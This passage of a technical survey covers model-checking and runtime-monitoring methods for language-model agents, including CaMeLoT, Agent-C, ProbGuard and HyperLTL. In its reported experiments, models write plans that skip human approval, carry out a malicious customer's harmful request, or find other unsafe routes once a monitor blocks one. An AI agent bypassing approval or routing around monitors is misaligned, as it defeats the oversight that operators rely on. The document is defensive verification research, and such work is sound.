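3. It labels each state with the tool called there, the tools called earlier on the path, and whether the arguments are trustworthy.
4. It passes the transition system and the CTL formulas to nuXmv, a model checker from the developers of NuSMV.
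5. If a formula fails, it converts the counterexample into written feedback, and the first language model revises the plan. This continues until a plan passes or the allowed number of attempts runs out.

The trust labels have four levels, from highest to lowest: constants in the plan, values from the user, outputs of external tools, and anything the second language model has extracted. A value computed from several others gets the lowest of their levels. Suppose a plan reads the messages in a chat channel, has the second model find Bob's email address in them, and sends a message to that address. The recipient is then "tainted", so the formula AG (*send* → *recipient trusted*) fails in the state where the plan sends the message.

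Leaving out the conditions keeps the transition system small, but it adds paths that the plan can never take. If a formula must hold on all paths, these extra paths can cause false alarms but cannot hide a violation. For example, a plan may scan five attachments in a loop and then close a ticket. In CaMeLoT's transition system, one path scans attachments forever, so "the ticket is eventually closed" is false, although the real loop ends after five rounds. A fairness assumption that every loop eventually ends would remove this false alarm. Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge that their abstraction can block safe plans, but they do not mention such an assumption.

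### Four formulas for a security team

Their main example is an agent that handles alerts about possible intrusions into a company's computers. It can isolate a computer, which means cutting it off from the network. These are four of the seven requirements on its plans, with shortened names:

| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| confirm the affected computer before isolating it | A(¬*isolate* U *confirmed*) |
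| get human approval before any drastic action | AG (*isolate* ∨ *block* ∨ *disable* → *approval requested*) |
| resolve or escalate every ticket | AG (*open ticket* → AF (*resolve* ∨ *escalate*)) |
| do not isolate directly after scanning attachments | AG (*scan* → AX ¬*isolate*) |

The propositions *isolate* and *scan* are true only in the state where the plan makes that call. *Confirmed* and *approval requested* become true with the corresponding call and stay true, because CTL has no past operators and the state has to record that the call happened.

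The first formula is stronger than its description. The U operator requires confirmation to happen on every path, so a plan that dismisses a false alarm without confirming any computer violates the formula. AG (*isolate* → *confirmed*) would require only that confirmation come before isolation.

The second formula is weaker than its description, because it requires only that the agent has asked for approval, not that anyone has given it. The safe plan in the experiment requests approval and isolates the computer in the next line, without checking the reply. This plan satisfies the formula, but in practice it would isolate the computer even if the reply were "no". Nikolaou and colleagues treat tools as black boxes, so their transition system does not contain the reply.

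The third formula is the request-response pattern. The fourth depends on what counts as a step. A plan can satisfy it by making any other call between the scan and the isolation.

The other three formulas require the plan to isolate a computer at some point, to open a ticket before certain actions, and never to block a network address taken from tainted data. Nikolaou and colleagues remark that a linear temporal logic would have been enough for their examples. This is correct for all seven formulas, since deleting the path quantifiers does not change their meaning.

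### Unsafe plans and everyday tasks

To test the formulas, Nikolaou and colleagues wrote one safe plan and seven unsafe variants, each violating a different formula. CaMeLoT caught all seven. A simplified version of CaMeL that tracked only tainted data caught one, the plan that violated the formula blocking tainted addresses. The researchers expected this because they had chosen formulas that go beyond CaMeL's policies. The result shows that CaMeLoT can express more kinds of requirement, but a test with one plan per formula cannot show how often it would catch faults in practice. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote four unsafe plans in response to requests such as "skip the approval because time is short". CaMeLoT caught all four, and the simplified CaMeL caught none.

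The safe plan also shows that the seven formulas are consistent as requirements, because it satisfies them all. It satisfies the formula about tainted addresses vacuously, since it never blocks an address.

CaMeLoT can replace many of CaMeL's own policies but not all of them. Of 28 policies for AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, CaMeLoT fully covers 22. The other six depend on facts that are unknown before the plan runs, such as who has access to a shared file. The researchers then ran both systems on 97 AgentDojo tasks, with Claude Haiku 4.5 writing the plans:

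| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| both systems allow the plan, and it does what the user wanted | 42 |
| the plan fails to do what the user wanted under both systems | 22 |
| both systems block the plan | 17 |
| the plan succeeds only with CaMeLoT | 9 |
| the plan succeeds only with CaMeL | 7 |

Excluding the 22 failures, the two systems agreed on 59 of 75 tasks. None of the tasks contained an attack, so the 17 plans both systems blocked came from harmless requests. Plan repair, which the researchers had largely switched off for this test, might have fixed some of these plans.

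The 22 failures show that a plan can satisfy every security policy without completing its task, so CaMeLoT can also derive formulas from the user's request. A language model picks from ten types of requirement, such as "*b* only after *a*", and fills in the names of tools. Ordinary code then writes the CTL formula, so it is always well formed. The derived requirements named exactly the right actions in 85 of the same 97 tasks. In three others, they correctly treated an action as conditional. In the remaining nine, the formulas were well formed but required the wrong set of actions.

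Two of the ten types need CTL. In one example, the user asks the agent to check recent transactions and to change the password if something looks suspicious. AF *change* would reject a plan that changes the password only when necessary, so CaMeLoT uses

AG (*check* → EF *change*)

which requires that changing the password remains possible after the check. LTL cannot express this, so the remark that it would have been sufficient does not apply here. The formula is also weaker than the request. Because the transition system ignores conditions, a plan that changes the password only if nothing looks suspicious satisfies it too. The extra paths, which cause only false alarms for formulas about all paths, can make an EF formula true when the real plan violates it.

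### Thirty properties of a task life cycle

A plan check needs a complete plan in advance, but many systems have a main agent that divides a request into sub-tasks, hands them to other agents or tools, and adjusts its plan as results come in. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) describes such a system with two models, one for the main agent, called the host agent, and one for the life cycle of a sub-task. A sub-task begins as "created" and may pass through stages such as "ready", "dispatching", "in progress" and "failed". It should end as "completed", "canceled" or "error", where "error" means that all attempts at recovery have failed.

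They define 16 properties for the host agent and 14 for the life cycle. Three formulas, with shortened names, show the main types:

- liveness: AG (*request* → AF *response*), meaning that every user request eventually gets a response;
- safety: AG (*start*ᵢ → *parents completed*ᵢ), meaning that sub-task *i* starts only after all the sub-tasks it depends on are complete;
- fairness: AG (*call* → AF *answer*), meaning that every call to another agent eventually gets an answer.

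Allegrini and colleagues label two properties as fairness, one for calls to agents and one for calls to tools. Both have this last form, which is the same request-response pattern as their first liveness property. Fairness is usually an assumption about paths rather than a requirement. They also describe their fairness property as an assumption, which is the more sensible reading, since the host agent cannot force someone else's agent to answer. To use it this way, a designer has to restrict the check to paths on which calls get answers. If the formula is listed as a requirement instead, a system can fail the check because an outside agent does not answer.

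Some of the properties follow from others. The property that every request leads to clarification or to a plan is redundant, because two others require that the agent eventually clarifies every request and that every clarified request eventually leads to a plan.

The properties can also conflict with each other. Suppose sub-task 2 needs the result of sub-task 1, and sub-task 1 ends in "error". Then:

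- "error" is permanent, so sub-task 1 will never be complete;
- sub-task 2 may start only after sub-task 1 is complete, so it never starts;
- the host agent may respond to the user only after it has started every sub-task, so it never responds;
- every request must eventually get a response.

This is a situational conflict like the one between the care robot's rules for falls and fires. The requirements are compatible as long as nothing fails permanently. After a permanent failure, the host agent can meet them all only by replacing the plan with one that omits sub-task 2. A user would probably want to hear about the failure, so the best repair is to let the host agent respond when a sub-task can no longer start.

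Allegrini and colleagues define the properties but do not check them on any implementation. In their case study, they explain which properties would protect which parts of a system from attack. They leave the automatic derivation of models from code to future work.

### Checking each call against a log

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang et al., 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that checks an agent's tool calls while the agent is running. Agent-C logs every call with its arguments, its output and relevant facts from the tools' databases. The designer writes constraints on this log, mainly requiring that one call be preceded or followed by another. For example, before the agent opens an order, it must have successfully looked up a customer by email, and the order must belong to that customer.

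The last condition goes beyond plain LTL, in which a designer would need separate propositions for every combination of customer and order. Kamath and colleagues compare their language to first-order LTL, which can refer to data. Their language has no counterpart to X, so it could not express the ban on isolating a computer directly after a scan.

When the language model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to a copy of the log and uses an SMT solver to check whether any continuation would satisfy all the constraints. If none would, the agent does not make the call, and the language model has to propose another. With open models, Agent-C can discard just the faulty part of the text, while closed models have to generate the whole call again.

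Agent-C can enforce a "before" constraint, which is a safety property, by blocking calls alone. An "after" constraint is harder to enforce because it requires the agent to act. If the model tries to stop before making a required call, Agent-C can detect this but cannot make the model issue the call. The session then ends with an error status, and the proof that complete sessions obey the constraints excludes these sessions.

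Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark in which a second language model plays the customer of a shop or an airline. The table gives percentages of tasks without and with Agent-C:

| Model and setting | Policy obeyed | Policy obeyed and task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0 → 100 | 76.5 → 80.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0 → 100 | 42.0 → 43.5 |
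| GPT-5, shop | 91.9 → 100 | 71.0 → 73.6 |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3 → 100 | 38.0 → 42.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 37.7 → 100 | 25.5 → 53.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3 → 100 | 17.3 → 35.8 |

The 100 per cent figures follow from the design, since Agent-C refuses every call that would break the encoded policy. The last column is more informative. It shows that the agents finished more tasks within the policy, even though blocking calls could easily have prevented them from finishing, and that the weaker model gained most. In 17 further shop tasks with a malicious customer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29.4 per cent of cases without Agent-C and in none with it. The checks take time, so an ordinary task with Qwen3-32B took 480 seconds on average, compared with 333 without Agent-C.

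### Predicting danger from recorded runs

Some dangers arise from a series of actions that are each safe on their own. For example, a household robot may turn on the stove, start another task and leave the kitchen. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt et al., 2025) uses the CTL formula AG ¬*unsafe* to rule out such dangers, where *unsafe* might mean that the stove is on and the robot has been out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes.

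The monitor, ProbGuard, learns how the agent behaves from recorded runs. It reduces each moment of a run to a few true-or-false facts, such as "the stove is on", and counts how often one combination of facts follows another. In one example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on in the next step in 31 of them, which gives a probability of 16.85 per cent. The result is a Markov chain, a transition system with a probability for each transition.

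AG ¬*unsafe* is usually false in ProbGuard's chain. ProbGuard gives a small probability even to steps that never occurred in the recordings, unless the designer has ruled them out, so some path nearly always reaches an unsafe state. The monitor therefore uses a probabilistic version of CTL to compute the probability that the rest of the run satisfies G ¬*unsafe*. If this probability falls below a threshold, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to the language model's prompt.

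Wang and colleagues tested this on simulated household tasks with GPT-4o-mini as the language model:

| Monitoring | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| none | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| stop if the probability of staying safe is below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| stop if it is below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| warn if it is below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping at the strict threshold prevents nearly all unsafe runs but also most useful work. The warning is a better compromise: it reduces unsafe runs by about two thirds and keeps four fifths of the completed tasks. However, the underlying probabilities are rough estimates, because Wang and colleagues learned each chain from only 30 runs. Their statistical guarantee for the household tasks would require between 530 and about 100,000 runs.

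They also tested the monitor on Apollo, a self-driving system that does not use a language model. The monitor warned of violations up to 38.66 seconds in advance, but at a threshold that also triggered an alarm in every safe test run. At the threshold with no false alarms, warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds in advance.

### Blocking actions and completing tasks safely

An agent blocked from one unsafe action may try another. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in agents built on language models. In one of these studies, which also used τ-bench, a monitor blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed.

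Dantas and colleagues note that this finding comes from a single study and needs independent replication. They give seven of their nine main conclusions the lowest grade for certainty, meaning further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures.

Agent-C's results are very different, with a lowest figure of 35.2 per cent, although Kamath and colleagues also count a task only if the agent completes it and obeys the policy. The studies differ in more than the monitor, so one cannot attribute the gap to a single cause. Kamath and colleagues also tested DynaGuard, a monitor in which a language model judges each call. With Qwen3-32B as the shop agent, DynaGuard raised the share of tasks that obeyed the policy from 37.7 to 77.1 per cent, but the share that were both compliant and completed fell from 25.5 to 9.6 per cent. A monitor can therefore increase compliance while reducing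 the number of tasks the agent completes within the policy, and a count of blocked actions does not show this.

### Do these specifications cover stability and consistency?

Most of the formulas in these four works require one event to come before or lead to another. ProbGuard checks one prohibition at a time and does not address whether an agent's behavior stabilizes or whether its requirements are consistent with each other.

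The nearest thing to a stability formula is in Allegrini and colleagues' life cycle. They require every created sub-task to end as "completed", "error" or "canceled", and they make the last two permanent with formulas such as AG (*error* → AX *error*). There is no such formula for "completed". One of their safety properties even gets in the way, because it requires the previous state of a completed sub-task to be "in progress". If "previous" means one step earlier, a sub-task that stays completed for two steps violates the property. With a corrected version of this property and the missing formula AG (*completed* → AX *completed*), the life cycle would satisfy

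AG (*created* → AF (AG *completed* ∨ AG *error* ∨ AG *canceled*))

which has the same AF AG pattern as the CTL stability formula. It would apply to the status of each sub-task, but not to the beliefs or decisions of the language models involved.

CaMeLoT's policies include AF *done*, which requires a plan to end. None of the formulas covers the process of writing the plan, which can loop like the robot that keeps switching between the lift and the stairs. The language model may fix one violation by introducing another, then return to its first plan to fix the second. The limit on repair attempts guarantees that this process ends, but it may end without an acceptable plan.

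Agent-C comes closest to testing mutual consistency. Before each call, it checks whether all the constraints can still be satisfied together. Running the same check on an empty log would show whether the constraints are satisfiable from the start. But the solver can assume whatever future tool outputs make the constraints satisfiable. Suppose an airline's agent must issue a ticket after charging a customer, and may issue a ticket only after a check has found a free seat. The solver allows the agent to charge the customer first, because a later check might find a seat. If the flight is full, the agent can no longer satisfy both constraints, though it could have done so by checking for a seat before charging the customer.

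CaMeLoT can combine a company's fixed policies with requirements derived from each request, but it does not check these formulas against each other. The fixed policies in the security example include AF *isolate*, which requires every plan to isolate a computer. If a user asks only for a summary of the latest alert, the derived requirements may forbid every action with side effects, and so include AG ¬*isolate*. No plan can then pass, and the language model would use up its repair attempts. nuXmv could detect this conflict before the language model writes a plan, by testing whether the two formulas are satisfiable together.

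## Properties that CTL and LTL cannot state

CTL and LTL do not measure time or likelihood. The stability formula can therefore hold for an agent that settles too late to be useful, and the consistency formula fails even if the agent's rules clash in only one run in a million. The two logics also cannot express some requirements that compare different runs. A check covers only the rule base that the designer gave to the model checker.

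### Deadlines

If *S* is true in the settled valuations, F *S* requires the reasoning to settle but sets no time limit. If F *S* holds without a fairness assumption, Burns and colleagues' result for stabilizing systems implies that the reasoning settles within as many steps as there are valuations. But this limit can be far too high, as with the 30-variable binary counter, which takes more than a billion steps.

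With a fairness assumption, there may be no limit on the number of steps an agent takes to reach a conclusion. An agent with the rules *q* → *q* and *q* → *p* concludes *p* on every fair run, but it may first apply *q* → *q* any number of times. LTL cannot express the requirement that some fixed number of steps is enough for all runs. If an LTL formula expressed this requirement, then for every number *k* it would hold on all runs of a system in which the agent applies *q* → *q* at most *k* times before it concludes *p*. Every fair run of the original agent is also a run of one of these systems, so the formula would hold for the original agent too, even though that agent has no limit.

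Prompt-LTL adds a "prompt-eventually" operator for this purpose. *Robust, Expressive, and Quantitative Linear Temporal Logics* (2018) defines it as requiring its argument to become true within the next *k* steps, where *k* is a bound. According to *Promptness and Bounded Fairness in Concurrent and Parameterized Systems* (2019), if a scheduler can delay a process without limit, only bounded fairness makes such requirements achievable. For a rule-based agent, bounded fairness means that the engine may pass over an enabled rule at most a fixed number of times. An engine that alternates between the two rules concludes *p* by its second step.

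If the designer knows the bound, plain LTL is enough, because nested X operators can count steps as nested AX operators do in CTL. However, a limit of 500 steps needs 500 nested operators. The designer can instead add a step counter to the model and check G (*count* = 500 → *S*), but this can multiply the number of states by about 500.

A designer can measure real time with a timed automaton, whose clocks all advance at the same rate. Each transition can require a clock's value to lie within an interval and can reset clocks to zero. Suppose each reasoning step takes 2 to 5 milliseconds. One clock, reset at every step, enforces these limits. The six-rule example settles in six synchronous steps, so it takes 12 to 30 milliseconds. The timed formula F[0,30] *S*, "settled within 30 milliseconds", is therefore true, but F[0,25] *S* is false.

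Timed logics differ in how they treat intervals that start after the current moment. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, requires the first event at which *S* holds to fall inside the interval, so a run in which *S* first holds at 12 milliseconds violates F[20,30] *S*. Under the more common reading, the formula is true if *S* holds at any event in the interval.

A clock can take infinitely many values, but an algorithm by Alur and Dill groups them into finitely many regions, so it can decide whether a timed automaton has an accepting run. Bollig notes that timed model checking remains decidable, but soon becomes undecidable if one adds statements about what an observer knows.

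### Probability

CTL and LTL cannot state how likely it is that two rules clash. The formula G ¬*C* is false whether they clash on half of all runs or on one run in a million. Probabilistic CTL, or PCTL, replaces the quantifiers A and E with an operator P that refers to a probability. For example, P≤0.01 [F≤99 *C*] means that the probability of a clash within 99 steps is at most 1 per cent. If P=? replaces P≤0.01, the model checker calculates the probability.

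A designer who wants to tolerate rare clashes between rules must specify a period, because the probability of at least one clash grows with the number of reasoning cycles. Suppose a robot has the rules *order* → *go* and *person* → ¬*go*. In each cycle, *order* is true with probability 0.5 and *person* with probability 0.02, independently of each other and of earlier cycles. The rules then clash in 1 per cent of cycles. The probability of at least one clash is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent, over 100 cycles, and 1 over an unlimited run.

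The robot framework LISA (Limited Instruction Set Agent) produces models for such calculations. *Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability* (Izzo, Qu and Veres, 2016) developed it from Jason, an interpreter for belief-desire-intention agents. In each cycle, a Jason agent selects one event, one plan that responds to it, and one action from its active plans. A model must represent all these choices and the events still waiting. A LISA agent handles all events in the same cycle and carries out the next action of every active plan, so the only choice left is which plan to use for an event.

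Izzo, Qu and Veres (2018), in *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning*, describe the agent's state at the end of a cycle by its beliefs, its current events and its position in each plan. They assume the designer knows the probability of each percept and each action outcome. If no event leaves the agent a choice between plans, the current state determines the probability of every possible next state, and the model is a Markov chain. If there is a choice, the model is a Markov decision process, in which the agent first chooses a plan and chance then determines the next state. The probability that a property holds in a decision process depends on how the agent chooses, so it has a minimum and a maximum.

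For the agent to be a Markov chain, plans for the same event need contexts that exclude each other, just as opposing rules need guards that exclude each other. Izzo and colleagues state a weaker requirement, that all plans have different triggering conditions, which is not quite enough. A triggering condition consists of an event and a context, and two different contexts can be true together. For example, "block explored, while the sea is calm" and "block explored, while some areas are unexplored" are different conditions, but one event can trigger both plans.

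A script translates the agent's program into the input language of PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. Every belief and every plan becomes a variable. The programmer states how likely each percept is, after how many cycles it appears on average, and how much this varies. Suppose "go left" is the first action of plan 2 and "go right" is the second action of plan 4. The query

P<sub>max</sub>=? [F (*plan*₂ = 1 ∧ *plan*₄ = 2)]

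asks for the maximum probability that the agent ever does both at once.

Their case study is a boat that searches for mines. It has ten plans, three logic rules and four percepts. If it misses some areas, it can go back immediately or at the end of the mission. They wrote one version that leaves this choice open and one that does not:

| Model | States | Building the model | Answering the query | Probability of finishing within 100 steps |
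|---|---|---|---|---|
| decision process | 270,268 | 38.1 s | 1.9 s | at least 0.6357 |
| Markov chain | 157,072 | 38.1 s | 2.1 s | 0.6389 |

PRISM can answer further queries without rebuilding the model, so Izzo and colleagues also propose that the agent use PRISM during the mission to compare the available plans and choose the one most likely to succeed.

The designer still has to check stability before calculating any probabilities with these models. A LISA agent applies its logic rules in each cycle until they reach a stable conclusion, and the Markov chain moves to its next state only when the cycle ends. If the rules loop forever, the cycle never ends and the chain has no next state.

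### The same facts, the same decision

A designer may want an agent to make the same decision whenever it has the same facts. LTL cannot express this requirement, which concerns pairs of runs. Suppose one robot always turns left when it receives an order, and another always turns right. Both meet the requirement, so an LTL formula that expressed it would hold on every run of both robots. Now suppose a third robot receives the same order and turns left in some runs and right in others. Each of its runs is also a run of one of the first two robots, so the formula would hold for the third robot as well, even though it violates the requirement.

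CTL can handle the simplest case, in which both runs start from the same valuation, with the test for two possible outcomes, EF AG *b*=1 ∧ EF AG *b*=0. But often only some of the facts should matter. Suppose a robot should help anyone who asks, but has the rules

- *asked* ∧ *owner* → *help*
- *asked* ∧ ¬*owner* → ¬*help*

where *asked* and *owner* are known variables. The reasoning settles in one step without a clash or reversal, and each starting valuation has only one outcome. The CTL test finds nothing wrong, because the model checker evaluates it separately in each starting valuation. To detect the fault, one has to compare a run in which the owner asks with a run in which someone else does.

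Nesting path quantifiers does not make it possible to compare two paths. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) shows that in a formula of the form AA φ, the second quantifier picks a new path and the first path no longer matters. This is also true of CTL\*. For final decisions, a designer can get around this by adding a state with a one-step transition to each starting valuation. A CTL formula evaluated at that state can refer to several starting valuations, but it needs a separate clause for each combination of relevant facts, so 20 facts require 1,048,576 clauses.

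Clarkson and colleagues call requirements on sets of runs "hyperproperties" and introduce HyperLTL to express them. A HyperLTL formula begins with quantifiers that give names to runs, and each proposition then carries the name of the run it refers to. The rest uses the ordinary operators of LTL, which advance all the named runs together. *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2021) describes standard LTL as the part of HyperLTL that has a single quantifier. With *asked*₁ for the value of *asked* on run π₁, the requirement on the robot is

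∀π₁ ∀π₂ ((*asked*₁ ↔ *asked*₂) → FG (*help*₁ ↔ *help*₂))

The condition before the arrow compares the starting valuations. The formula is false for the two rules above because *help* settles to true if the owner asks and to false if somebody else does.

Replacing FG with G would require the two runs to agree at every step, so it would also reject an agent that reaches the same decision more slowly for strangers. Clarkson and colleagues use the stricter form to define observational determinism, which requires runs with the same public inputs to have the same public outputs. This is a security property because it prevents the outputs from revealing anything about secret inputs.

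An ordinary LTL model checker can test the robot's requirement if the designer gives it two copies of the agent, a method called self-composition:

1. Copy every variable and rule, and add the number 1 to the names in one copy and 2 to the names in the other.
2. Let both copies take a step at the same time. If only one copy moved in each step, a path could leave the other at its starting point forever.
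3. Allow only starting valuations in which *asked*₁ and *asked*₂ are equal.
4. Check the LTL formula FG (*help*₁ ↔ *help*₂).

A single path of the combined system represents two runs of the agent. In the example, the model checker can return a path on which both copies have been asked, but only the first has been asked by its owner. After one step, *help*₁ is true and *help*₂ is false. If the agent has 1,000 reachable valuations, the combined system can have up to a million reachable pairs.

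Self-composition works when the requirement covers all pairs of runs. Other requirements are met only if a suitable second run exists. For example, for every run of an agent that handles private messages, there may have to be another run without private messages that looks the same to an outsider. Clarkson and colleagues write that self-composition does not seem able to express such requirements. HyperLTL can express them with ∀π₁ ∃π₂, but they are harder to check. The group's 2014 prototype handled both kinds of requirement, but only for systems of up to ten states.

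The extra expressive power also makes the consistency of requirements harder to check. Clarkson and colleagues prove that satisfiability is undecidable for HyperCTL\*, the branching-time version of their logic. This means no program can determine, for every set of requirements in that logic, whether some system meets them all.

### Rules that change

A model checker's result applies to one rule base. Removing *b* ∧ *c* → ¬*d* from the six-rule example makes it loop, and adding two sensible rules makes the household robot keep changing its plan forever. Neither adding nor removing rules is therefore safe in general.

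If the designer knows in advance which rules may be added or removed, a single check can cover all the combinations. Each optional rule *g* → *b* becomes *on* ∧ *g* → *b*, where *on* is a known variable that records whether the rule is in force. Ten optional rules multiply the number of starting valuations by 1,024. The check covers changes between reasoning cycles, but not rules the designer did not anticipate.

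Some agents learn such rules from experience or from other agents. In *Runtime Verification of Agent Properties*, Costantini, Dell'Acqua and colleagues argue that repeating a full check whenever an agent learns something would take too much computation, and that nobody can list all the situations the agent will meet. They propose that the agent check itself while it runs.

*Self-checking Logical Agents* (Costantini, 2012) develops this idea with A-ILTL, which adds time intervals to LTL. G<sub>m,n</sub> φ means φ holds from time *m* to time *n*, and F<sub>m,n</sub> φ means φ holds at some point in that interval. Each state contains the agent's program, which is its current set of rules, and a record of past events, so a formula can also refer to changes in the rules. *Assert*(ρ) means rule ρ belongs to the program from the next state, and *retract*(ρ) means ρ belongs to it now but will not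 in the next state.

The agent evaluates these formulas on the run so far. A formula such as G<sub>m,n</sub> φ counts as provisionally true before the interval begins, and remains so as long as φ holds within it. At the end of the interval, which Costantini calls the "crucial state", the agent can make a final decision about whether the formula is true. If the formula fails, the agent makes a repair, which can include adding or removing rules.

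In Costantini's example, an agent looks after a bank's cash machine. When a customer enters the room, the agent expects the customer to leave within five minutes. It checks every 30 seconds and alerts an operator if the customer stays longer. After the agent has filled the machine, the cash must remain above a minimum for eight hours, however many customers make withdrawals. If it runs low, the agent refills the machine and reconsiders the standard amount. If there is a robbery, this requirement no longer applies, and the agent calls the police instead.

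A designer could use the same method for consistency. When the agent adds a rule at time *t*, it can check G<sub>t,t+100</sub> ¬*C* and retract the rule if a clash occurs. The proposition *C* has to include every pair of opposing rules that the new rule creates. The agent also has to record why it retracted the rule, or it may learn the same rule again and keep adding and retracting it, which would be a new form of instability, in the rule base instead of the beliefs.

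Self-checking detects a clash only if the agent reaches it, and by then the agent may already have acted on one of the conflicting conclusions. Costantini presents self-checking as a complement to checks made in advance.

### Watching a running agent

A monitor, a program that checks a running agent, has access to only a finite log. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) studies a version of LTL for this situation with three verdicts: "true" if every infinite continuation of the log satisfies the formula, "false" if none does, and "?" otherwise.

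The verdict on FG *p* is always "?", because after any log *p* may stay true forever, which satisfies the formula, or keep switching between true and false, which violates it. Bollig therefore classifies FG *p* as not monitorable. The stability formula has the same problem, since any log can continue with constant values or with endless reversals. By contrast, a single state can refute G *p* or confirm F *p*. Amjad and colleagues show that the common requirement G (*request* → F *granted*) is no easier to monitor than FG *p*, because any log can continue with every request granted or with one that nobody ever grants.

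A monitor can do better if it also has a model of the agent, because it can then ignore continuations that the model rules out, as Bollig's monitors do. For example, if a synchronous agent's rules never clash, the monitor can confirm or refute stability for the current reasoning cycle by checking for repeated valuations, as Qu and Veres suggest. The monitor does not need to observe every variable. In the rule base *a* → ¬*b* ∧ *c*, ¬*b* → ¬*c*, every run that starts with *a* true reaches a clash after one step, so a monitor that observes only *a* can predict the clash.

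Without a full model, a monitor needs a requirement with a time limit. For an engine that goes through its rules in a fixed rotation, the number of rules is enough to design one. The six-rule example has eight rules if each sets only one variable. Let *V* be true when the last eight steps have brought neither new input nor any change of value. Every rule has then had its turn at the same valuation and changed nothing, so the valuation is settled. The bounded requirement is

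G (*input* → F≤16 *V*)

This allows one rotation for the reasoning to settle and another to confirm that it has settled. To evaluate *V*, the monitor only needs to count consecutive steps without a change, resetting the count to zero after each change or new input.

The table compares two orders of the eight rules, both starting from 1???. The first is the order in which Qu and Veres list them, and the second has *b* ∧ *d* → ¬*c* moved to seventh place:

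| | Original order | Changed order |
|---|---|---|
| steps that change a value | 1 to 8 | 1, 2, 3, 7 and 12 to 15 |
| valuation after step 8 | 0110 | 0101 |
| valuation after step 16 | 0110 | 0101 |
| longest series of steps without a change | 8 | 4 |
| result | *V* becomes true at step 16 | *V* is still false at step 16 |

With the changed order, the agent loops endlessly. The monitor can report a violation at step 12, when a value changes and only four steps remain. If *V* had required only four steps without a change, the monitor would have wrongly accepted this agent at step 11.

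The monitor reaches a verdict on each input within 16 steps if no new input arrives before then. It can never confirm the whole formula, because a later input may still lead to a violation. The formula is also stricter than stability, since an agent whose reasoning settles after ten steps violates it. A designer who can accept a longer delay can replace 16 with a larger number.

Eight steps without a change prove that the engine has settled only because it tries every rule within those steps. An agent built on a language model does not cycle through rules in this way, so a long period without changes is evidence that it has settled, but not proof.

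## What a passed check proves about the real agent

A passed check is a result about a transition system. To draw a conclusion from it about the robot or program that will actually run, an engineer needs an argument with five premises:

1. Everything the agent can do also happens somewhere in the model.
2. The propositions in the model match the facts they stand for.
3. The environment behaves as the engineer has assumed.
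4. The formula expresses what the engineer meant.
5. The model checker's answer is correct.

If all five premises are true and the check passes, the agent has the intended property. If any premise is false, the agent may still have the property, but the check does not prove it.

### Models with too many runs or too few

A model over-approximates an agent if it includes all the agent's runs and possibly others. It under-approximates the agent if it includes only the agent's runs but omits some of them.

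If an LTL formula holds on every run of an over-approximation, it also holds for the agent, because the over-approximation includes all of the agent's runs. However, the check can raise false alarms, because a counterexample can be a run that the agent never takes. For example, the real plans never follow CaMeLoT's endless loops.

A check passed on an under-approximation proves nothing about the runs that the model omits. For example, with the rules *order* → *go* and *person* → ¬*go*, a model in which *person* starts out unknown passes the check for clashes because it has no run in which someone is in the doorway. Any set of test runs is also an under-approximation.

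A CTL formula also depends on where runs branch, so a model that includes all the agent's runs is not enough. The late-choice and early-choice systems, used earlier to show that LTL cannot express the fork, have the same label sequences. If the agent is the late-choice system and the model is the early-choice one, no run is missing, but the consistency formula AG ¬(EX *b*=1 ∧ EX *b*=0) is true in the model and false of the agent.

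The model must therefore simulate the agent. This means that each state *s* of the agent has a counterpart in the model with the same labels, initial states have initial counterparts, and for every step from *s* to a state *t*, the model has a step from the counterpart of *s* to a counterpart of *t*. Any CTL formula that holds in the model then also holds for the agent, provided its only path quantifier is A once all negations are moved directly in front of propositions. The stability formula already contains only A. The consistency formula contains two Es, but it is equivalent to AG (AX ¬(*b*=1) ∨ AX ¬(*b*=0)), which contains only A.

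Formulas that still contain E do not carry over in this way. Suppose a robot must always be able to get back to its charging bay, which is behind a door. This requirement is written AG EF *charging*. The engineer does not know when the door is open, so the model lets the door open at any step. The formula passes because a path to the bay exists from every state. The real door may stay locked all night, so the formula may be false of the real robot.

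EF results carry over to the real agent from an under-approximation instead, because the agent can take every path in such a model. An under-approximation is not enough for AG EF *charging*, because it may omit states that AG has to cover. An engineer can handle this by marking the steps in the model that are certainly possible, then applying A to all steps and E only to the marked ones.

An engineer can also check the agent's own program instead of a separate model. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) use AJPF, a model checker that runs the actual code and goes back to try every alternative at each choice. This removes the translation step in which Qu and Veres reversed a rule. The inputs still need a model, and the researchers let them vary freely. In one check, a car's driver could therefore brake and accelerate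 at the same time. They point out that a faulty sensor could report this seemingly impossible combination.

### Sound reasoning from false beliefs

Suppose a delivery robot has the rule *clear* → *drive*, and its camera does not detect a glass door. The robot believes *clear* and concludes *drive*. Its rules do not conflict and its beliefs stop changing after one step, but it drives into the door. The formulas for consistency and stability only compare the agent's beliefs with each other, so they can all be true when the beliefs are false.

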